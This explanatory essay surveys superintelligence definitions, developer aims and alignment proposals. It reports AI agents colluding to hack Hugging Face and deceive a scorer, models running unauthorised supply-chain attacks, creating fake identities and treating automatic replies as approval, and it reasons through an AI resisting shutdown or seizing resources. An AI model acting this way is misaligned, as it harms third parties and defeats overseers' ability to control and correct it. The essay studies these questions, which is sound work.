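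Misunderstanding may explain some of this. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could and couldn't do with the open internet. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, it is unclear how far Mythos 5 recognised that its targets were real people. An agent that thinks its targets are simulated may attack them even if it would be unwilling to hurt a real person, although acting on such a guess is reckless.

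### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier that month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Ignorance is a less convincing excuse for this attack. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control.

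The agents were taking a test that required them to break into programs using one specified weakness, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. The test designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. They soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, so they set out to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

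The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside the limits of their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information useful to others. Railton hoped that intelligent systems would see the value of cooperation, and these agents did, but they cooperated with one another at the expense of the people whose systems they broke into.

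The agents also behaved more coherently than Hägele and colleagues' results might suggest. Hundreds of them pursued a shared aim for days, and one handed out hundreds of assignments, although their coordination sometimes broke down. The exception that Hägele and colleagues allow for may apply here. If training rewards a model for passing tests, the model may consistently aim to pass, whether or not it does what the tests were meant to measure.

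The incident shows that a highly capable model can recognise that an act is wrong and do it anyway, but it provides little evidence about whether more capable models do this more often. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, which the investigators call "highly-persistent", and nearly all the rest were copies of Sol. No weaker model faced the same temptation at the same time. One researcher noted that the agents' training had encouraged collaboration in certain cases, which may explain why they helped one another so readily. The investigators relied heavily on Sol to analyse the enormous records, and they warn that it may have described the agents too charitably.

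### Skill and willingness

AISI has since compared three OpenAI models in a simulated version of such a temptation. It looked at supply-chain attacks, which hide harmful code in software that other people use. These attacks were outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI normally uses to block this kind of activity.

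These figures seem to show that the most capable model behaved worst. But an agent has to be both willing and able to complete an attack:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If Astra and Sol both tried in 40% of runs, then Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%, and they differed only in skill. If both instead succeeded in 60% of their attempts, then Astra tried in about 49% of runs and Sol in about 11%, and they differed only in willingness to try.

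Astra is certainly more skilled. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, covers hacking tasks that the models had permission to do. On one set of long tasks, Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%. If each model's attempts in AISI's simulation succeeded at the same rate as on those tasks, Astra must have tried in about 49% of runs and Sol in about 23%, so Astra would have been more willing as well as more skilled.

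However, the difference in skill may be larger than that on harder tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes results AISI published in December for a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The models had been told to break in, so this doesn't measure their willingness to misbehave. But if supply-chain attacks are as hard for Sol as this network was, skill alone could explain why it completed so few.

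| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misconduct in about 54,000 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |
| Supply-chain attacks completed outside the scope of a test | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| Success at Irregular's long hacking tasks | 27% | 59% |
| Breaking into AISI's well-defended network | No completed run | Every completed run |

Help Net Security also quotes AISI as saying that Astra carried out other unauthorised activities, such as creating fake identities to deceive software developers, at a higher rate than the older models. This suggests that Astra was more willing to attack, though inventing a convincing identity also takes skill. The best measure of willingness would count every attempt, including clumsy ones that a model soon abandoned.

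Astra behaved better than Sol in one respect, because it often asked for permission to attack and Sol never did. An automatic reply told Astra to use its own judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. Loosemore wanted machines to consult people before doing anything drastic, but this rule achieves little if the machine treats any answer as approval.

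The two sets of results for Astra may be compatible, because they come from different situations. OpenAI's coding tasks resembled routine work. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra began AISI's simulation with a summary of earlier failed attempts. It therefore had reason to think the permitted methods wouldn't work. Training may have taught Astra to behave well when it can succeed honestly, without making it equally willing to accept failure. AISI also says Astra may have acted differently because it saw signs that it was in a simulation.

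OpenAI suspended the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Punto Informatico attributes this to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the company said it had added stricter safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. Such safeguards limit what people can get a model to do, so they don't show whether its values have improved.

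### How to separate capability from training

A developer usually makes a new model larger, trains it on different data and changes its safety training all at once. If the new model behaves better, outsiders can't tell which change was responsible, and the developer may not know either. To find out, researchers would have to vary capability and safety training separately.

Researchers could train models of several sizes on the same data, then give copies of each model different amounts of the same safety training. Some copies would get none, but they would still need to learn to follow instructions, because base models often don't answer questions reliably. The researchers would then give every copy the same moral questions, routine work and tasks that can be completed only by cheating, and would count attempts to cheat separately from successes.

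Suppose a small model and a large one both try to cheat in 40% of the impossible tasks without safety training, and in 10% after it. Capability would then have made no difference to their willingness to cheat. If the large model tried in only 20% of tasks before any safety training, capability by itself would have reduced cheating attempts. But if the same training reduced the rate to 10% in the small model and only to 25% in the large one, developers would have to do more safety training with each new generation just to keep conduct from getting worse.

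A more capable model might instead learn more from the same examples, because it better understands what they have in common. Greater capability would then improve behavior only in models whose developers were trying to train them to behave well, and it might also make bad training more effective.

Outside researchers could run a small version of this experiment on model families whose developers publish both the base models and the tuned ones. But the results might not hold for the largest models, which only a few companies can train. Those companies could run the full experiment, but they would have to build some highly capable models without safety training and keep them secure during testing.

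## What are developers and governments aiming for?

A company has to decide what behaving well means before it can train a model to do it, while lawmakers have to decide which systems to restrict. Bills and campaigns mostly define superintelligence by what a system can do. Several developers and researchers instead describe the superintelligence they want, and add a quality such as care or good character.

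Lawmakers have good reason to leave qualities such as wisdom out of their definitions. Suppose a law banned superintelligence and, like Bostrom in 1998, included general wisdom in the definition. A company could then legally build an unwise machine that beat everyone at engineering, finance and persuasion, even though it would be more dangerous than the wise machine the law banned.

### Definitions in bills and campaigns

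In September 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill called the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
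2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making and learning.
3. It could potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control, which would pose substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

The second condition is much easier to meet than Bostrom's definition, because a machine only has to match humans, and only in most domains. The third makes the definition stricter again, but it concerns a system's capabilities rather than its goals. A benevolent machine that could rewrite itself to escape its safeguards, but never would, might still meet the definition.

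The bill does deal with behaviour elsewhere, by setting up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to estimate how likely each advanced system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include deceiving the system's operators and any "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines broadly enough to cover a system that acts against its operators' instructions. On a literal reading, a model that refused to help its operator falsify safety records would have caused an incident. So would the two Claude models that openly refused to help with AISI's simulated safety research. The programme would therefore measure something close to Good's docility, and a system could score well by obeying anybody.

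In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. The one-sentence demand doesn't define superintelligence, but a context note in the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A machine could fall far short of this and still be a superintelligence under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

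*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories, along with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. A short statement with a loose definition is probably easier for such different people to sign. But the statement's conditions are fairly demanding, because they would prohibit even a superintelligence that everybody believed to be kind if nobody could control it.

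A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further and would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Under the second criterion alone, a program that only designed viruses could count as superintelligent if one of them could kill everyone. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need that department's approval before releasing a system to the public.

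The ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify one's own functions. GPT-6 Astra invented fake identities to deceive software developers in AISI's simulation, so it may already have one of these characteristics. The ability to deceive people is hard to separate from the ability to understand them. A doctor who can tell how a patient will react to bad news could use the same skill to mislead him, and we trust her because she doesn't. A ban on the ability would therefore also cover honest systems that have it.

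### The White House makes everything superintelligent

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, published in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* applies that term to any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Under the order, a program that recommends films therefore counts as "Super Intelligence", even if it doesn't outperform people at any task.

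The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) concludes that the order changes very little for now, since it amends no statute and puts no duties on private companies. But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition of AI, which must reflect the capabilities praised in the order, such as amplifying human ingenuity and enabling new forms of creativity. If Congress adopted it, every law that relies on the current definition could start to cover different products.

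The order may also affect how companies talk. After the midterm elections in November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably require a formal process and could face a free speech challenge. If the new usage spreads, people who campaign for a ban on superintelligence will have to explain that they don't mean ordinary AI such as spam filters.

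On the same day as the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", the most advanced models of the day, whether or not those models are superintelligent. Arnold & Porter describe four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as they should, with particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

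The accord's stated purpose, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is to ensure that the companies' technology "behaves as intended". What counts as intended behavior depends on the company, so a chatbot that flattered lonely customers to keep them subscribed would qualify if its developer had designed it to do so.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Arnold & Porter think it could still have legal consequences. Regulators might act against a company that broke its public promise, and customers, insurers or courts might come to expect the same controls from companies that never signed.

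### Which systems would a rule cover?

The table applies four of these definitions to imaginary systems. The question-answering machine is like Armstrong's Oracle and takes no actions of its own.

| System | Executive order | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 2025 statement | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that recommends films | Yes | No | No | No |
| A program that only designs viruses, one of which could kill everyone | Yes | No | No | Yes |
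| An agent that matches people at most tasks and could rewrite itself to escape control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as a precursor |
| A machine that answers every question far better than any human | Yes | Only if someone could easily turn it into a self-modifying agent | Yes | Yes |

None of the answers would change if the system were wise or kind. They also matter less under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill than the table suggests, because the bill's duties apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, whether or not it is superintelligent. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about four months to do that many.

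These developers would have to take part in the testing programme and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. If they released a system without complying, they would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would also advise Congress on which systems might become superintelligent and how to respond. The bill mentions nationalisation as one option.

Computing power is a convenient threshold because a developer can count it and estimate it before training begins. But it doesn't measure what a system can do or how it behaves. If a more efficient method made a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations as capable as one trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the bill would cover only the second. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.

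The bill's ban on deployment also applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a system. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model, so the ban would not have stopped OpenAI from running them. The company would still have had to join the testing programme if the model was above the threshold. Despite this limit, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, welcomes the bill. Its author finds only a few small problems and thinks the programme would help the government keep up with a fast-changing technology.

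### Superintelligence that serves people

Microsoft's target includes a purpose as well as a level of ability. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Microsoft AI, announced that the company would work towards "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. He wanted it to have limited autonomy and to focus mostly on particular problems, such as diagnosing disease.

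Much of this would limit what the machine can do rather than give it virtues. Such limits could still be useful, because a diagnostic program that can't act outside a hospital is safer whether or not it cares about the patients. But a system that surpassed people only in medicine would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. Microsoft could point to good results from its own diagnostic software, which are evidence of skill. Those results don't show how to train a far more general system to keep serving people, or which people it should serve when they disagree, as when a hospital wants a bed back and the patient wants to stay another night.

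Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had set out a different aim in July 2025, which was to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them achieve their own goals. The machine would supply the cleverness to pursue whatever goals its user chose, as in Bostrom's account of intelligence. If two neighbours disagreed about a fence, each would have a machine to argue their side brilliantly, but neither machine would be responsible for finding a fair solution.

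Zuckerberg also hoped that these systems would help people become who they aspire to be, which is hard when their goals conflict. A man who wants to stop gambling may also want to place a bet tonight. To help him, the machine has to work out which of these goals he would stand by, and perhaps risk annoying him. Even personal superintelligence would therefore need some of the judgement about goals that psychologists call wisdom. Zuckerberg's announcement described products and ambitions but no method for teaching a machine that judgement.

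### Mothers and fellow creatures

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people could keep a superintelligence submissive. At a conference in August 2025, he argued that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts. The only example he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, which it can do because evolution made her care about it. He admitted that he didn't know how developers could technically give AI such instincts.

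The comparison supports part of what Hinton wants, since it shows that someone far more capable can still care about someone weaker. A mother who could easily ignore a crying baby usually doesn't. But the baby has much less control than he suggests. Although it can make its mother get up at night, it can't make her hand over the scissors. A maternal superintelligence might likewise overrule us whenever it thought we were about to hurt ourselves. A mother also tends to put her own child ahead of other people's, so a machine with the same instinct might favour whoever it regarded as its children.

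Human parents normally expect their children to grow up and make their own choices. An AI that was always cleverer than us might never think we were ready to do the same. It would need a good caregiver's skill at letting a child choose, as well as the instinct to protect.

In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested building an AI that cares about all sentient life, meaning every being that can feel. He thought this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. He suggested that people may feel empathy because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, and that an AI might model others this way too, because it is efficient.

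This is close to Pearce's argument about shared pain, and it has similar gaps. Nobody knows whether such a machine would be sentient, or whether it would use the same system to model itself and us. An AI that cared equally about every sentient being might also give humans little priority. If there were a thousand sentient AIs for every person, and their interests conflicted with ours, equal concern for each individual would usually mean siding with the AIs. Sutskever recognised that humans might become a small minority of sentient beings. His case rested on an analogy with the brain, and he offered no training method or supporting experiment.

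### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic has gone further than Hinton or Sutskever in turning its aim into instructions. In January 2026, it published a constitution describing the character it wants its Claude models to have. It wants them to have good values and practical wisdom, meaning the ability to act well in real situations more than skill at moral theory. This idea of practical wisdom mostly matches Aristotle's.

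The constitution mostly explains reasons instead of listing rules, although it includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic worries that a narrow rule could teach a model the wrong lesson. A model that learned to recommend a therapist whenever somebody mentioned feeling sad, even when this didn't help, might come to see itself as an assistant that puts protecting itself before helping people. The research on emergent misalignment makes this a reasonable concern.

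The document also asks Claude to give human oversight priority over its other ethical values while AI is at its present stage. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or try to escape to stop people correcting it. Anthropic asks for this because its training might fail to produce good values without anybody noticing. Good character and obedience to an overseer will usually lead to the same action, but they can conflict.

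Anthropic uses the constitution in training. Models help write example conversations in which its principles matter, and help judge which of several answers fits them best. Most of the other proposals lack such a method, but only the models' conduct can show whether it works, and the record so far is mixed. Two Claude models from before the constitution committed no confirmed sabotage in AISI's study, while Claude Mythos 5, released after it, went outside the limits of a hacking test. Asking a model for practical wisdom therefore does not guarantee that it will have enough.

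### Four principles from Buddhism

Some researchers have tried to teach AI wisdom from a particular tradition. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also circulated as *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, draws four principles from Buddhism and related traditions:

- Mindfulness is continuous attention to one's own thinking, so that one can correct it.
- Emptiness means holding every objective lightly, since none is fixed or final.
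- Non-duality means not drawing a sharp line between oneself and others.
- Boundless care is active concern for all beings, an idea the paper takes partly from Doctor and colleagues' work on the Bodhisattva.

Mindfulness is a form of metacognition, and boundless care is benevolence on the largest possible scale. Emptiness would lead an AI to doubt its own goal, which a paperclip maximiser does not do.

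The principles may be less compatible than they seem. An agent that holds every objective lightly should presumably hold boundless care lightly too, and so could abandon it. If care is the exception, the agent has a fixed final goal after all, and its developers have to make sure they chose the right one. Non-duality can also extend only to members of a group, as cooperation did among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

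To test the principles, the researchers prompted OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to reflect on them. They reported that it then gave safer answers to a standard set of hazardous requests and cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or betray each other. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

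More cooperation isn't always wiser. Over ten rounds against a partner who always betrays, a player who always cooperates earns nothing and gives the partner 50 points. A wise player would soon notice the betrayals and change her approach. The game also leaves out harm to outsiders, so two companies fixing prices could follow the same strategy as two friends sharing chores.

A bigger problem is that the researchers propose building the principles into the machine, but they tested prompts. They hope for an "intrinsic alignment" that doesn't depend on outside enforcement, but a prompt is an outside instruction that a user or developer can replace. GPT-4o's training data included a great deal about Buddhism, and the model could describe how a compassionate person would behave. When a prompt asked it to think about compassion, it may have just done what the prompt suggested. To show that the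 four principles matter in themselves, researchers would have to compare them with an equally long prompt that plainly asked the model to be careful and cooperative. They would then have to train a model on the principles and test it, without a reminder, on tasks that rewarded it for ignoring them.

### A wisdom explosion

Chris Leong, who writes about AI safety, suggests that people try to start a "wisdom explosion" instead of Good's intelligence explosion. They would first build wise AI advisers, perhaps by training them to imitate wise people. The advisers would help their developers make better decisions, including about how to build the next advisers, and each round would leave people and machines a little wiser.

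One attraction is that the first rounds might not need a machine that acts on its own. An AI adviser could tell a company to delay a release, warn a government that it had misread a rival, or point out that nobody had consulted the people affected. Leong also hopes that reckless developers will be less interested in wisdom than in raw power, which would give careful developers an advantage.

But wisdom is harder to improve in a loop than engineering. A machine that designs a faster chip can test it within months. An adviser that tells a mayor to keep a polluting factory open may have to wait thirty years to learn whether the town was better off, and even then nobody will know what would have happened if the factory had closed. If the first advisers were slightly too cautious, or too inclined to agree with their developers, they might recommend successors with more of the same fault. Judgement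 could then get worse with each generation, even if each one sounded wiser to the one before.

Advice can also serve any user's ends. An adviser with good metacognition would help a dictator stay in power, just as it helps a swindler. The dictator might arrest fewer people and rule for longer. Leong could reply that a truly wise adviser would question the dictator's goal or refuse to help. It would then need good ends as well as good judgement, and its developers would face the same task as Anthropic. If it only questioned the goal and left the choice to him, the outcome would depend on whether he listened. A reckless ruler could instead use a cleverer machine that didn't question his goal.

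## What would each kind of superintelligence do?

Even a well-meaning government might get very different results from different kinds of superintelligence. Suppose a region of five million people is in famine, and the national government asks a superintelligence to end the famine within five years. Some of the region's farmers and herders object to the plan. After two years, a new government tells the superintelligence to stop.

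The machine could be any of four kinds. A clever system has one fixed target, a number that measures the famine. An indifferent system understands exactly what the government means but doesn't care, and helps only as a means to another goal. A benevolent agent cares about people and acts on its own view of what is good for them. A wise adviser has excellent judgement but no aims of its own, and only gives advice. Real systems would probably mix these qualities.

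### The clever system

The government needs a number for the target, so it uses the international definition of famine. An area is in famine if at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children suffer from acute malnutrition, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day of hunger or related disease. In this region, that rate is 1,000 deaths a day. A system whose only goal was to get below the threshold could stop at 950 deaths a day, or nearly 350,000 a year. It could also move the hungriest families across the regional border. It might do either even if it knew that nobody wanted this.

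Officials could set the target at zero deaths and keep counting people who leave the region. The system might then take grain from a neighbouring region that it had not been told to feed. The officials have to anticipate every such gap, and the system is better at finding them than they are.

When herders block a road to protect their pastures, the system treats them as a delay. It will negotiate generously or have their leaders arrested, whichever clears the road sooner. When the new government tells it to stop, it predicts that hunger will return if it obeys, so it has a reason to disobey.

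### Why different goals lead to the same means

That reason doesn't depend on any wish to live. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Omohundro argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, he gives the example of a chess robot, which he says would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It can't play while it is off, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. More computers would help it play better, so it will try to break into other machines and copy itself.

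He doubts that simple barriers would help, because a capable system will treat them as problems to solve. For example, if its designers made it hate changing its own code, it might build a second machine to run the improved code.

Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence. Some instrumental goals help to achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides survival and resources, he lists better reasoning, better technology and keeping one's final goal unchanged. He avoids the word "drive" because the machine need not feel any urge. Most people have no drive to file a tax return, but they file one because not doing so would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

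Even a modest goal can lead to unlimited expansion. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent will continue unless checking interferes with something else it values. Similarly, once nobody in the region was hungry, the clever system could still build more satellites to look for households it had missed, and fill more warehouses in case the next harvest failed.

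The argument has exceptions. It assumes a goal that extends into the future, so a system that only had to deliver one rainfall forecast by noon would have no reason to keep running afterward. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to protect a particular copy. Bostrom adds that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent without advanced technology, or for one whose equally powerful rivals have already taken what is available. More intelligence isn't always useful either. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and digests part of its brain.

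LessWrong's *Basic AI drives* describes two rarer cases. In one, an AI might have the goal of using as few resources as possible. In the other, two AIs share a goal, and the weaker one might destroy itself to let the stronger one take over. So the clever system would have a good reason to step aside if the new government wanted to replace it with a better one that had the same target.

Omohundro and Bostrom also differ on how consistent such agents would be. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles until she ran out of petrol. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove inconsistencies like this, since other agents could exploit them. Bostrom points out that an agent loses little by keeping inconsistent beliefs if it never meets anyone who could exploit them. A machine with several loosely connected aims might therefore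 keep them, and its behaviour would be harder to predict from any single aim.

### The indifferent system

Suppose the indifferent system's final goal is to control as much computing power as possible. It understands that the government wants a lasting recovery, not just a better number. It also expects success to earn it public trust and new data centres, so it does the job properly. It listens patiently to the herders, works out what each wants to hear, and offers them a fair deal if a reputation for fairness is useful.

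People rely on this kind of arrangement every day. A haulage contractor who feels nothing for the hungry may still deliver grain on time, because he wants to be paid and to stay out of prison. The arrangement works because customers and courts are strong enough to hold him to it.

A superintelligence might not stay within their reach. Bostrom accepts that people could arrange for an agent with an unrelated goal to achieve it by promoting human welfare. But if the agent ever expected to do better by harming people, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". The indifferent system would stop when told to, as long as the government could switch it off. If it had already placed copies of itself abroad, it might refuse. The government would have to ensure that the system gained more by cooperating than by refusing, for as long as it existed.

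### The benevolent agent

A benevolent agent won't leave 950 people a day to die because they fall below a threshold. But wanting people to fare well doesn't tell it what faring well consists of, or how to weigh one person's good against another's. Suppose it has three plans:

| Plan | Deaths within five years | Later effects |
|---|---|---|
| Send food and dig wells | 20,000 | Herders keep their way of life, but another famine kills 100,000 people in forty years |
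| Resettle everyone in coastal towns | 5,000 | 400,000 herders lose a way of life they want to keep, and the later famine still kills 100,000 |
| Build irrigation first | 40,000 | Nobody dies in a later famine |

An agent that wants to save as many people as possible now will choose resettlement. One that counts future deaths equally will choose irrigation, since the three totals are 120,000, 105,000 and 40,000. One that gives great weight to what people want for their own lives may send food and dig wells. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* calls fulfilling preferences the most plausible definition of the moral good, but many philosophers would choose happiness or a list of goods such as health and friendship.

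In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) treat this variety as a serious challenge for anyone who wants to build a moral machine. Consequentialist theories all hold that the right act is the one with the best results, but they differ on other points. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton call these points "free variables" and note that people's intuitions conflict about how to set them. A programmer who tells a machine to bring about the best results has therefore left most of the moral decisions open.

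Some goals would be disastrous. An agent that maximised average happiness could let the most miserable people die, because that would raise the average. A professor who defended this theory would probably still share her lunch with a starving child, but a machine may have only the theory, without the habits, sympathies and neighbours that restrain her. Shulman and colleagues compare machines that implement a theory with people who hold the same explicit principles, and conclude that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology to succeed fully. In a companion paper, *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), they note that machine ethics usually assumes that machines will be less capable than people and that designers will develop them gradually within human society. Under those conditions, people can usually correct a bad theory before it does much damage.

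The herders' refusal to move raises the problem of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. The benevolent agent cares about the herders, so it has a reason to listen to them that the clever system lacks. But that care may also lead it to move them against their will if it believes they will be better off.

Some herders may refuse because of a false rumour that the towns have cholera. Others may know all the facts and still prefer to risk dying on their own land. In *On Liberty*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill said that you may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he knows the bridge is risky, you should let him decide. By this standard, the agent should correct the rumour and then let the informed herders stay. Their children are a harder case, because they haven't chosen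 the risk.

Mill's distinction is harder to apply when one side knows vastly more than the other. A superintelligence would be better informed than the herders about almost every choice they made, so it could nearly always say that they didn't understand the danger. It might also be able to talk almost anyone into anything, in which case the herders' agreement would be poor evidence that they had made up their own minds.

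The order to stop is hardest for this agent to accept. If it expects 50,000 people to die when its work ends, its concern for them gives it a reason to carry on. It will obey only if it also values people's right to govern themselves, or doubts its own judgement enough.

### What people would want if they were wiser

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a way to avoid choosing a theory of the good. He gave the example of a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A follows his instructions but doesn't give him what he wants. If he had known more, he would have asked for box B.

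Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. He also wanted it to need more agreement to do something than not to do it.

The proposal uses cleverness, in the form of prediction, to make up for the wisdom that programmers lack. It also leaves room for moral progress, whereas a machine built to enforce the values of an ancient Greek city's citizens might still be defending slavery. In the famine, nearly everyone's wiser self would presumably want the children to eat, so the machine would feed them. If the herders' wiser selves still disagreed about moving to the towns, the machine would leave that choice to the herders.

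But people's wishes might not converge as they learned more. Two neighbours who thought harder about religion could end up disagreeing more, and their conclusions might depend on which arguments they heard first. If very few wishes agreed, the machine would do very little. Someone also has to decide whose wishes it should start from. Yudkowsky chose all living humans, partly so that no group would have a reason to fight for control of the machine. That leaves out animals and future people unless enough living people would, on reflection, care about them.

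The proposal can also be paternalistic. A herder who refuses to move may hear that she would agree if she were wiser. She can't question this imaginary version of herself, and the more it differs from her, the less reason she has to accept that it speaks for her. The machine would treat the order to stop the same way, and might conclude that a wiser version of the new government would not give it.

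Nobody knows how to write "what people would want if they were wiser" as a goal for a machine, and people couldn't easily check the machine's answer. To predict millions of minds accurately, the machine might have to simulate them in such detail that the simulated people could suffer.

### The wise adviser

A wise adviser would first ask why people are hungry. There may be plenty of grain at the port, but families can't afford it or a militia controls the road. It would set out the three plans, say how sure it was of each estimate, and point out that choosing between them depends on how much the government values the herders' way of life. It would want to know why the herders objected, since they might know that the valley chosen for irrigation floods every ten years. When the new government told it to stop, it would, because it has no project of its own to protect.

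This makes the adviser the safest of the four to switch off, but it would help a dictator or a government that wanted the region to starve. It must also have some aim that makes it answer well. If that aim were strong enough, the adviser would have its own reason to seek more computers and avoid shutdown.

Suppose the adviser's designers therefore give it enough concern for people to refuse to help with a massacre. It now has a reason to resist some orders, and as it gets better at predicting, humility about facts gives it less reason to defer. Humility means having no more confidence than the evidence supports. A junior doctor defers to a consultant because the consultant usually knows more. But if the adviser is right about famine relief 95% of the time and ministers are right 60% of the time, an adviser that judges its own ability accurately will trust itself over them.

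Humility about its own values could have a different effect. Suppose the machine now runs the relief effort and thinks there is a 5% chance that its values are faulty in a way it can't detect. If they are faulty and it carries on, two million people will die. If they are sound and it stops, 50,000 will die.

Expected deaths if it carries on = 0.05 × 2,000,000 = 100,000

Expected deaths if it stops = 0.95 × 50,000 = 47,500

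The machine should stop, even though it is 95% sure that its values are sound. But if it puts the chance of a fault at only 1%, the figures become 20,000 and 49,500, and it should carry on. The two options are equal when the chance of a fault is about 2.4%. Whether the machine defers therefore depends on its own estimate of that chance, and a machine with faulty values may estimate it poorly.

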